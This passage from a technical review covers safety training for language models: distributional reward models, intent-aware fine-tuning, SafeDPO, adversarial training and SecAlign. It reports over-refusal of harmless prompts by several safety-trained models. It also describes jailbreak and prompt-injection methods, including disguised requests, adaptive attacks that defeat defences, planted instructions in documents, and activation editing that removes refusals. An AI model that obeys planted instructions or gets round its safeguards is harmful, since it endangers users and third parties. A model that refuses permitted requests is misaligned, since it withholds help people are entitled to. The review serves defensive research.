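where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression after the minus-log is the probability that a score drawn at random for a is higher than one drawn for b. The categorical form computes the same probability by adding up all the combinations of scores in which a comes out ahead, and counts ties as half.

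The labels contain no scores, so the model has to learn the spread of a response's scores from inconsistent comparisons. A wide distribution best fits a response that beats strong rivals under one objective but loses to weak ones under the other. More labels of the same kind would not narrow that distribution. DPL therefore differs from the methods covered by *RewardUQ* (2026), which estimate the uncertainty that comes from training a reward model on limited data.

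The distributions also give a measure of how much hidden context matters in a dataset:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² near 1 means the text of the prompt and response accounts for almost all the variation in scores. DPL attributes the remaining share, 1 − r², to hidden context.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
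|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms detected the mixture without access to the objectives. But a value of 0.53 corresponds to mixed objectives in one column and a single objective in the other, so a developer would need a comparison value from the same kind of model.

### Judging by the lowest scores

The 1% quantile of a distribution is the score that 99% of it exceeds. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 2.33σ. In another invented example, the harmful answer has the higher mean but a much wider spread:

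| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1.0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

According to this model, the harmful answer wins 65% of comparisons, but the quantile rule picks the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the same pattern for a prompt for a Wikipedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The answer that complied had a higher mean and variance than the refusal, but its low quantile was lower.

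However, the quantile rule does not measure harm. A refusal also gets mixed scores, high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness. The quantile favours the refusal only if the helpfulness labels count less against it than the harmlessness labels count against the harmful answer. If both distributions were equally wide, the quantile rule would pick the harmful answer, as the mean does.

### What the experiment found

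These are the results for reward models trained on both kinds of label:

| Reward model and rule | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

DPL lowered the jailbreak rate only when combined with the quantile rule. Both DPL models did worse than the standard model when judged by their means. With the quantile rule, categorical DPL scored the harmful answer higher for 25 of the 187 prompts, compared with 47 for the standard model, which is a larger difference than sampling error would usually produce. Mean-and-variance DPL did so for 38 prompts under the same rule, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

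The researchers had to alter the data to get a clear effect. In the original HH-RLHF, most prompts in the harmlessness half are attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness half are ordinary requests. A reward model can therefore infer from the prompt which objective the annotators used. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset using the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the relabelling also added noise. The 25.1% therefore doesn't measure how much pooled labels contribute to jailbreaks of real chatbots. A disguised request might still cause a model trained on the original data to apply the wrong objective, by making a harmful prompt look like one from the helpfulness half.

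The test was also too narrow to show resistance to attack. Each reward model, built on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, chose between two ready-made answers. The test did not include training a chatbot on the cautious scores or letting an attacker adapt to them. A policy in training could learn to produce answers whose spread the reward model underestimates, and a fixed set of 187 pairs cannot reveal this. These figures are not evidence about the security of current models.

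### Keeping a set of reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, ran the same kind of test on a method called POPL. It keeps many reward functions, each of which should fit a set of preferences that are compatible with one another. POPL finds them by lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Start with a population of candidate reward functions.
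2. Shuffle the preference pairs and go through them in order. At each pair, discard the candidates that rank it wrongly, but skip the pair if every remaining candidate does.
3. When one candidate is left or the pairs run out, copy a survivor into the next population. Reshuffle and repeat until that population is full.
4. Add small random changes to the new candidates and start again.

If the preferred answer in an early pair of the shuffle is a refusal, the surviving candidates will tend to favour refusals. When the preferred answer in a later pair is harmful, perhaps none of the survivors will rank that pair correctly, and the program skips it. Another shuffle may put the second pair first and keep candidates that favour harmful answers. Over many shuffles, the population comes to include both kinds of candidate, although no label records the objective behind it.

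For the jailbreak test, a population of 1,000 candidates evolved for 100 rounds. The candidates differed only in their last layer and shared the rest of the standard reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained, so the procedure took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Averaging the scores of 100 reward functions from the final population gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Judging each answer by the 10th percentile of the 100 scores instead lowered the jailbreak rate to 15.0% and the helpfulness accuracy to 65.7%.

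POPL thus had the lowest jailbreak rate of the pooled-data methods when none used a cautious rule. With cautious rules, categorical DPL's rate was 1.6 points lower than POPL's, a difference of three prompts out of 187. But the rules were not equally cautious, because DPL used the 1st percentile and POPL the 10th.

A set of complete reward functions also preserves information that DPL discards. Suppose each of two replies in a conversation pleases one group and annoys another. DPL produces the same distributions whether one group dislikes both replies or each group dislikes one. POPL distinguishes these cases because each of its reward functions scores both replies. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that this matters for sequences of actions, not for single responses like those in the jailbreak test.

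If the labels contain no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is provably Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy satisfies all the same preferences and more. Real labels include careless clicks, and one that comes early in the shuffle eliminates the candidate reward functions that ranked that pair correctly. Some reward functions in the final set may therefore fit mistakes instead of anyone's values.

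### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution fits mixed objectives poorly because it has only one peak. If half the labels imply a score of 1 for a response and the other half imply −1, a normal distribution with the same mean and spread has a 1% quantile of −2.3, although no label implies a score below −1. The categorical form can put a peak at each value, which may be why the quantile rule helped it more.

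Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, another common form of caution, can go wrong in the same way. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward that works for any distribution of scores:

r̃ = −β log( average of exp(−r / β) )

r̃ is the lowest expected score an opponent could achieve by shifting probability towards bad scores, after adding a penalty of β for each unit of KL divergence. It approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution it equals μ − σ² / (2β), the mean minus a variance penalty.

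Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 1 while two flag it with −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, close to the −1 from the two that flagged it. The variance penalty gives −2.6, far below any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default, because practical ensembles have too few members to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Their argument is theoretical and concerns errors in reward models more than disagreement between people.

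In *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026), Wang, He and colleagues dropped the assumption that the distribution of scores has a fixed shape. Their reward model turns random noise into a score in several steps, as an image generator turns noise into a picture, and 32 such scores make up the distribution. They compared these distributions with repeated human ratings of helpfulness. The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of responses that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

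Using the spread to choose between responses made little difference. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy by less than 0.4 points on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to trust the model. The model correctly picked the most harmless of several responses 61.2% of the time, and 68.2% of the time after the researchers set aside the 30% of cases where its choice was most uncertain.

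Other distributional methods make policy training more cautious. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) proposes a utility function that gives extra weight to low scores, so a response whose predicted scores have one good and one bad peak ranks below one whose scores are uniformly average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses the width of the predicted score range to make training more stable.

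### When the objective is known

Developers who record the objective behind each label don't have to infer it. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on helpfulness labels and a separate cost model on harm labels, then limits the average cost of the policy's answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of the policy's costs with the reference model's, and can give extra weight to the worst answers.

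They trained a model with three billion parameters and tested it on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. With one weighting that emphasised the worst answers, GPT-4o-mini judged the model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%, with ties on the rest. With equal weights, it judged the model's answers more harmful slightly more often than less harmful. Three of the seven weightings made the model less helpful than Safe RLHF. This comparison is closer to a real test than the jailbreak rates above, because the trained model wrote its own answers.

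*Hummer* (2024) presents a preference dataset designed to reduce conflict between objectives. When a reward model trained on this dataset was fine-tuned further towards any one objective, its jailbreak rate rose by less than 3%.

### The cost of caution

MultiPref includes a prompt about a video game in which players overthrow the US government. If the labels gave a compliant answer a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the same as the harmful answer above, the quantile rule would treat the two alike, and the model would refuse to help with the game. The helpfulness accuracy in the DPL experiment does not measure this kind of over-refusal, because it covers ordinary requests, not harmless ones that look dangerous.

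The rule can also penalise a response because it greatly benefits a few people. In the college example, including the grant information has a mean utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while leaving it out has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Normal distributions with these values have 1% quantiles of −7.3 and −0.1, so the cautious choice is to leave the grant out. Yet nobody's utility is below 0 with either response. The grant response's low quantile comes entirely from the large benefit to low-income students, which widens the fitted distribution in both directions.

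How often this happens depends on what people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues read a set of disagreements by hand and found that length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while the choice between complying and refusing played a part in only 5% and 4%. Wang, He and colleagues found that annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of MultiPref examples. A penalty on disagreement would therefore fall mostly on matters of style and miss answers that everyone recognises as harmful, though an ordinary reward model trained on harmlessness labels already gives those lower scores.

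DPL's estimates are also less reliable on real disagreement than on the relabelled HH-RLHF data. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the mean-and-variance form on individual annotators' labels, it predicted 53.3% of choices in MultiPref and 57.4% in HelpSteer2, compared with about 65% to 68% for standard reward models. One problem is that the loss treats the scores of the two responses as independent, although an annotator who likes one response will probably like a similar one. A version that accounted for this, for ties and for the strength of each preference was about as accurate as the standard models. However, given one pair of responses that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, it would identify the divisive pair only 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

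The most extreme disagreements may be a better guide to disputes over safety. Zhang and colleagues used a categorical reward model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, by how much disagreement it predicted over the answers. Of the 50 prompts ranked highest, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing. A developer could have people review such prompts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend for responses with widely spread predicted scores, without lowering the score of every answer that divides opinion.

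## How can training protect a model against adversarial prompts?

Training can make adversarial prompts fail far more often, but it does not stop attackers who keep adjusting their prompts to a particular defence. Some methods teach the model to work out what a request is for before answering it. Others change the preference pairs or the loss so that the model favours safe responses even when a prompt is adversarial. Where nobody can know the sender's purpose, developers can instead train the model to weigh how much harm an answer could do, regardless of who uses it.

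### Stating the intent before answering

Ordinary safety training may teach a model how to begin a refusal without teaching it what makes a request harmful. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) attribute many successful jailbreaks to this shallow training, which leaves models vulnerable to indirect or deceptive phrasing.

Intent-FT, which Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, propose, trains a model to write down the purpose of every request before responding:

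1. Take 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with a plain version of the same request.
2. Show both versions to a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. It writes a short passage that reasons from the disguised version to the plain one, followed by a safe response.
3. Have the same model state the purpose of 500 harmless prompts and answer them normally.
4. Fine-tune the target model to imitate all 600 examples.

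In use, the system adds a marker to the end of each prompt, which makes the model begin its response by stating the intent behind the prompt. This statement doesn't label the request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could trigger a needless refusal.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded only if the response scored 10. Both attacks in this table revise the prompt automatically, over and over. The figures are success rates in per cent:

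| Model and attack | No defence | Prompted to analyse intent | Trained to refuse plain harmful requests | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | 88 | 32 | 98 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive search | 90 | 17 | 92 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, PAIR | 99 | 89 | 100 | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, adaptive search | 99 | 92 | 94 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PAIR | 98 | 60 | 96 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, adaptive search | 63 | 48 | 48 | 0 |

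Intent-FT helped in every case, while more training on plain harmful requests hardly helped. But the strict definition of success leaves out some harm. Under the adaptive search, Qwen's responses had a mean score of 7.5. If 49 of them scored 10, the other 51 averaged about 5.1, so many of the attacks counted as failures still extracted some harmful content.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from stating the intent. The models in the fourth column were not trained on any disguised requests, while the Intent-FT models were trained on 100. A fairer control would train on the same disguised requests and safe responses, with the statement of intent removed.

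Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refuse less often than they did with no defence on 250 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. For instance, a model trained with Intent-FT interpreted a question about how to "smash" an exam as a question about doing well. Plain safety training made refusals much more common.

The researchers also repeated attacks that had succeeded against undefended models, this time adding Intent-FT's statements of intent. The statements stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and many of those on Llama, but fewer on Qwen. Supplying the intent is therefore not always enough, because the model also has to act on it.

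Someone who can edit the model's internal activations can still switch off many of its refusals, so the method offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Naming the disguise first

*ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has the model write out more of its reasoning. The researchers argue that a jailbreak, however disguised, must still lead the model to some harmful goal, so a model that recognises the disguise can work backwards to the goal. Their model first compares the prompt with a library of known disguises, which the developer supplies in the system prompt. It then states the underlying intent and checks it against a written safety policy before responding.

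The training set has 50,000 examples, of which 15,000 are harmful. In the first stage, the model imitates worked examples. During this stage, the program randomly leaves irrelevant entries out of the library, so the model has to learn to consult the library instead of memorising it.

The second stage applies DPO to single steps of reasoning. For each step, the model writes several candidates, and GPT-4o scores them against the known disguise, intent or verdict. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the DPO loss treats the original prompt and all earlier steps as the prompt. Because each pair isolates one step, a correct reading of the intent is not penalised when a bad answer follows it, as it would be in ordinary DPO on whole responses.

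ARMOR's failure rates were 4% and 8% against two automated attacks that adapt to the model, compared with 96% and 98% for its base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 44% and 66% for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024. ARMOR failed only on prompts whose intent it misidentified.

Zhao and colleagues also report that ARMOR cuts the success rate of unseen disguises to zero, but this holds only after the developer has added those disguises to the library. The four new kinds of attack succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time with the original library, and up to 20% with no library.

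ARMOR pays for this with more refusals. It complied with 86.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 96.8% for the base model. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Intent-FT | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training examples | 100 | 15,000 |
| Other training examples | 500 | 35,000 |
| Training | Imitation | Imitation, then DPO on each step |
| Written before the answer | Intent | Disguise, intent and policy check |
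| Worst result against prompt attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B | 49% | 8% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | Fewer than with no defence, on two models | 14.0%, up from 3.2% |

The attack results in the table are not directly comparable, because the attacks and judges differed. Both papers used PAIR, but with no defence, Qwen 2.5 7B failed 99% of the time in the Intent-FT tests and 15.6% of the time in the ARMOR tests. The ARMOR tests seem to have used ready-made prompts instead of adapting them to the model.

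ARMOR's results also assume that attackers can't see the reasoning or the system prompt. An attacker who knew the library could look for a disguise it doesn't include.

### Checking intent without training

*SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar effect from an unmodified model. The model first summarises the user's goal in one sentence, or several if the prompt is long. The system then gives each summary back to the model after a short opening phrase, chosen in advance because it triggers refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. If the model refuses any summary, the system rejects the whole prompt. Otherwise, the model answers the original prompt.

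On Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, SAID lowered the average harmfulness of responses to six kinds of attack from 4.34 to 1.05 on a five-point scale. The quality of ordinary answers fell from 3.84 to 3.76 out of 5.

Rejecting a prompt because of a single suspicious summary catches harm in one part of a long text, but it also increases false alarms. If the model wrongly refused 2% of harmless summaries, independently of one another, a harmless prompt with five summaries would have a 9.6% chance of rejection. SAID also depends on the model's existing judgement, because it can expose a hidden request but can't teach the model to refuse one that it would answer even if it were stated openly.

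### Putting safety labels into DPO

The methods above add a step before the answer. Preference training can also make the answer itself safer. Ordinary DPO does this badly when annotators chose the more helpful response and it was harmful.

SafeDPO needs one extra piece of information, a label marking each response as safe or unsafe. Before training, the method of Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, edits the preference pairs:

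- If the winner is safe, keep the pair.
- If the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, drop the pair.

In the earlier example of pooled labels, the harmful answer won 55% of its comparisons with a refusal, but after the edit the refusal wins all of them.

Let s(y) be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let m be the usual DPO margin. The loss on the edited pairs is

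−log σ( m − Δ [ s(y_l) − s(y_w) ] )

The bracket equals 1 when a safe response is preferred to an unsafe one and 0 when both are safe, so the offset Δ applies only to pairs that differ in safety. When the margin is 0, setting Δ = 2 raises the gradient weight on such a pair from 0.50 to 0.88.

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the best possible policy. That policy never gives an unsafe response, so its margin between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite, and remains infinite after subtracting Δ. In practice, training stops long before the margin is infinite, so Δ does affect the result. Values up to 20 worked well, but a value of 50 made the model less helpful.

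Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same offset in a different way. They subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every unsafe response and work out the loss that this implies. When the rejected response is unsafe, its penalty becomes an extra margin that the policy has to achieve. The offset therefore has the sign that the formula for the best policy requires, which is the opposite of the sign in A-IPO.

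The researchers behind SafeDPO trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and tested it on XSTest, which has 200 harmful prompts as well as the 250 harmless ones:

| Training | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on pairs with a safe winner | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% |
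| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping pairs with an unsafe winner was not enough, because it removed most of the bad examples without teaching the model to avoid them. Swapping the winner and loser in those pairs accounts for most of SafeDPO's safety, since the method already worked well with Δ = 0. This safety came with about 31 full or partial refusals of harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. In a human evaluation, five annotators rated the two methods almost equally safe (0.943 and 0.932) and helpful (0.499 and 0.497).

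The harmful XSTest prompts are direct requests. These results show that SafeDPO teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but not that it helps the model recognise disguised ones.

### Why safety training can spoil good answers

In *Suan* (September 2026), Cherednichenko and Klypa compared DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on models from eight families, including the recent Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests and worse at ordinary tasks. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, avoided most of these side effects but made the models only slightly safer.

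Part of the damage comes from DPO's loss, which depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses. If training lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 20, the margin with β = 0.1 is 1.5, and the loss falls even though both responses have become less likely. The lost probability has gone to other text that nobody judged. The researchers observed this decline in preferred responses with both DPO and SafeDPO. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, also blame overfitting, and adjust how strongly training pushes on each of the two responses.

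Suan's loss addresses the problem with two terms:

−log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ ) + β · sum over both responses of log cosh( ½ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

The first term is a preference loss without the reference model. The positive number τ reduces the gradient weight of each pair, so a pair's influence on training fades sooner. With τ = 1 and equally likely responses, the weight is 0.27 instead of 0.50. The second term is zero when a response is as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows if the response becomes more or less likely. It therefore penalises the fall in the preferred response's probability that DPO allows.

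SafeDPO's offset and Suan's τ have opposite signs, so SafeDPO trains towards a larger margin on safety pairs, while Suan trains towards a smaller one to avoid overtraining. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that Suan was nearly as safe as DPO, without the extra refusals or the loss of quality. However, they tuned Suan's settings in their own experiments and left the other methods at their published defaults, so SafeDPO might have done better with a smaller offset. They also measured safety on fixed collections of harmful requests, so their results are weak evidence of protection against attackers who adapt.

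### Training against perturbed inputs

A model that refuses one wording of a request may accept another. Adversarial training addresses this by attacking the model during training and teaching it to resist. Searching for attacks in real text is slow, because a prompt can change only in whole tokens and there are too many combinations to try.

A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues perturb these vectors instead of the words. For each harmful request, they find a small shift in the vectors that makes a harmful response more likely. The shifted vectors need not correspond to any real text. An earlier method that searched for real text needed about 128 times as many passes through the model to produce one training attack.

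Continuous adversarial preference optimisation, or CAPO, then trains the model to prefer a refusal y_w to the harmful response y_l despite the shift:

( h − 1 / (2β) )²

where

h = log( π(y_w | x + δ) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x + δ) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

This is the IPO loss, except that the policy receives the perturbed input while the reference model receives the original. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, and the loss rises equally on either side of it, so h = 4 has the same loss as h = 0. Penalising overshoot in this way should keep the model from refusing everything, and the method needs no separate set of harmless examples.

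The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests. The table gives the highest success rate among three automated attacks, and the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

| Model | Attack success before | After CAPO | Harmless requests answered before | After CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 17.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 40% | 0% | 97.5% | 90% |
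| Mistral 7B | 90% | 20% | 100% | 64% |
| Zephyr 7B | 87.5% | 0% | 100% | 72.5% |

Protection against artificial shifts thus carried over to attacks written in real words. The same training without the perturbations made Gemma no more robust, so they were essential. But a score of 0 out of 40 could still occur with a true success rate of about 7%, and the two larger models each refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

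Standard benchmarks missed these refusals because many of them present questions without chat formatting, and a model can answer a question well without that formatting but refuse it when a user asks it in a chat. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones in grammar, and found that models trained this way had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence, so changing the style of a harmful request could get it answered.

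### Ignoring planted instructions

Prompt injection requires different preference pairs from jailbreaks, because a model that finds an instruction planted in a CV should continue the recruiter's task instead of refusing. A-IPO's Attack-pref tests, which reward the model for ignoring an unrelated second question, resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaks, but they do not record who wrote each question.

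*SecAlign* (2024) builds that distinction into the training data. It starts with an instruction and some accompanying text, and inserts a second instruction into the text. The preferred response follows the original instruction, and the rejected response follows the inserted one. The model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO. No annotator has to judge the responses, because the position of each instruction determines which response is preferred.

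The model also needs a reliable way to tell the positions apart. SecAlign separates the trusted instruction from the untrusted text with reserved markers, and the software around the model removes any copies of those markers from the untrusted text. An attacker can still write an instruction into a CV, but can't make it look as if it came from the recruiter.

Imitation training on the correct responses would make them more likely, but it wouldn't directly train the model to avoid the incorrect ones. The preference loss widens the gap in likelihood between the two. SecAlign reduced the success rates of the prompt injections it was tested on to below 10%, including some that were much more sophisticated than those in its training data, and the model stayed about as useful as before.

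*Meta SecAlign* (2025) applied an improved version of the recipe to Meta's Llama 3 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and released the weights. The improved version gives untrusted text its own message role, separate from the system and user roles. Although the training examples were generic instructions, the protection carried over to calling software tools and navigating websites. On injection benchmarks, the largest model was more secure than several leading commercial models of the time.

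Those benchmarks mostly used attacks fixed in advance. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including Meta SecAlign, with attacks that adapted to each one. In their original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

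Repetition alone explains some of this gap. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Adaptive attackers do better because they learn from their failures. A low success rate on a fixed benchmark therefore indicates protection against careless attackers, who may well be the majority. To protect against determined attackers, developers have to limit what a model can do after an attack succeeds, as the NCSC recommends.

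Training a model to disregard instructions in documents can also go too far. Someone who asks an assistant to work through the tasks listed in an email wants it to follow that text, unlike the recruiter. The two cases differ in what the user authorised, which a model cannot fully determine from the text's position.

### When nobody can know the sender's purpose

Some adversarial prompts contain no disguise for a model to detect. A safety officer and a poisoner may ask exactly the same question about a toxic gas. A model that can only answer fully or refuse will either help the poisoner or withhold information from the safety officer.

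OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (August 2025) describes how the company changed its training for GPT-5. Its earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completion training judges the response instead. It penalises responses that break the content policy, with larger penalties for more serious breaches. It rewards safe responses for being helpful, which can include answering in part, or explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. Grading by severity separates a slightly risky answer from a catastrophic one, which SafeDPO's yes-or-no label would treat alike.

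OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, its refusal-trained predecessor, and that the mistakes it still made were less severe. The two models differ in much besides safety training, so comparing them can't show how much the new reward contributed.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and choosing the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to do serious harm. It can help with others, where the possible harm is small, even if most senders have bad intentions.

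In an invented example, 99% of the people who send a message are honest. A full answer is worth 1 to each of them but does 200 units of harm in the wrong hands. A limited answer, which covers general principles and safety advice, is worth 0.7 and does 20 units of harm:

| Response | Honest sender (99%) | Malicious sender (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | −200 | −1.01 |
| Limited answer | 0.7 | −20 | 0.49 |
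| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limited answer is best overall, although the full answer would be better for 99 out of 100 senders. If p is the share of malicious senders, the full answer scores 1 − 201p and the limited one scores 0.7 − 20.7p. The full answer is best when fewer than about 1 in 600 senders are malicious, and refusing is best when more than about 1 in 30 are.

These thresholds depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. With one malicious sender in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the full answer would score 0.80 and the limited answer 0.68. The share of malicious senders can also change with the policy, since a model known for giving full answers will attract people who want them. The figure of −20 holds only if a malicious sender can't piece together a full answer from many limited ones.

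### Can a model rely on intent at all?

The main objection to every method that reasons about intent is that a model can't verify what users say they intend, and attackers can disguise their intent when the model tries to infer it. A clarifying question helps in the boiled egg example because the user wants to be understood, but a malicious user will give whatever answer gets the model to comply.

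The example above shows how badly a stated purpose can mislead. Suppose that half the honest senders mention a relevant job, while 90% of the malicious ones claim to have one. Among senders who mention a job, the share with bad intentions is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 1.8%

That is higher than the original 1%, so the claim should make the model slightly more cautious. A claim is reassuring only if honest people are more likely than dishonest people to make it.

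Zhao and colleagues defend intent inference by arguing that a disguised prompt must still contain the harmful goal, or the model would have nothing harmful to produce. The argument works well for jailbreaks that hide a plainly forbidden request in a misleading story, and ARMOR's results support it, at least when attackers can't study ARMOR's reasoning. It doesn't help with the question about toxic gas, where the harm comes from what the sender does next.

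For such questions, a model does not need to determine an individual user's intent. Safe completions and the many-senders calculation treat intent only as a probability and limit the damage when the guess is wrong. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution says that unverified claims can make a harmless reading more or less likely, and that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for the result. Although this may settle who is to blame, the harm still counts in the average over everyone who might send the same prompt.

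Evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, can justify a fuller answer. If half of honest senders and 1% of malicious ones could pass the check, about 1 in 5,000 verified senders would be malicious. The full answer would then score 0.96 for verified senders, and everyone else could still get the limited answer.

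## What do these methods gain over standard ones, and what do they cost?

On data from real users, personalised reward models have so far predicted people's choices about as well as a standard reward model, and sometimes worse. They do much better when users disagree sharply, but most of that evidence comes from simulated users. Fine-tuning a reward model on one person's preferences can make it worse at judging safety. A personal profile can also be wrong or reveal more than the user intended.

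Researchers who test their own method choose the data and know how to tune the method, so comparisons by outsiders are a better guide. These are still imperfect, because they usually come from papers that propose a newer method and use the older ones as baselines.

### Retests on the choices of real users

One such comparison comes from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. Their method describes a user in words instead of numbers:

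1. A language model looks at the user's past pairs without the labels, guesses which response the user chose, and explains why. The program discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
2. The program does this ten times with different subsets of the pairs, and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices by the same user.
3. From these explanations, the language model writes a persona, a short description of what the user seems to like.
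4. A second search, with the persona in the prompt, picks the most informative past choices.
5. The persona and these choices go into the prompt of a language model that judges new responses.

The test covered 723 participants from PRISM and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Ryan and colleagues kept only requests that seemed open to personalisation and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted, using Llama models with three and eight billion parameters:

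| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no personal information | 54.2 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 52.1 | 55.2 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Standard reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Standard reward model with SynthesizeMe | 66.6 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 62.7 |

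The standard reward model beat VPL and PAL by 3 to 13 points. It had more training data because it does not need several labels per user and could use the unfiltered datasets. Adding SynthesizeMe to it changed accuracy by −2.5 to +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

When Cai and colleagues gave most methods the same embeddings, VPL matched the standard model on both PRISM and the Reddit summaries, so the extra data probably explains much of VPL's deficit in the earlier test. A fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe also tied with the standard model on PRISM, at 64.4%, and led by only 0.3 points on Reddit.

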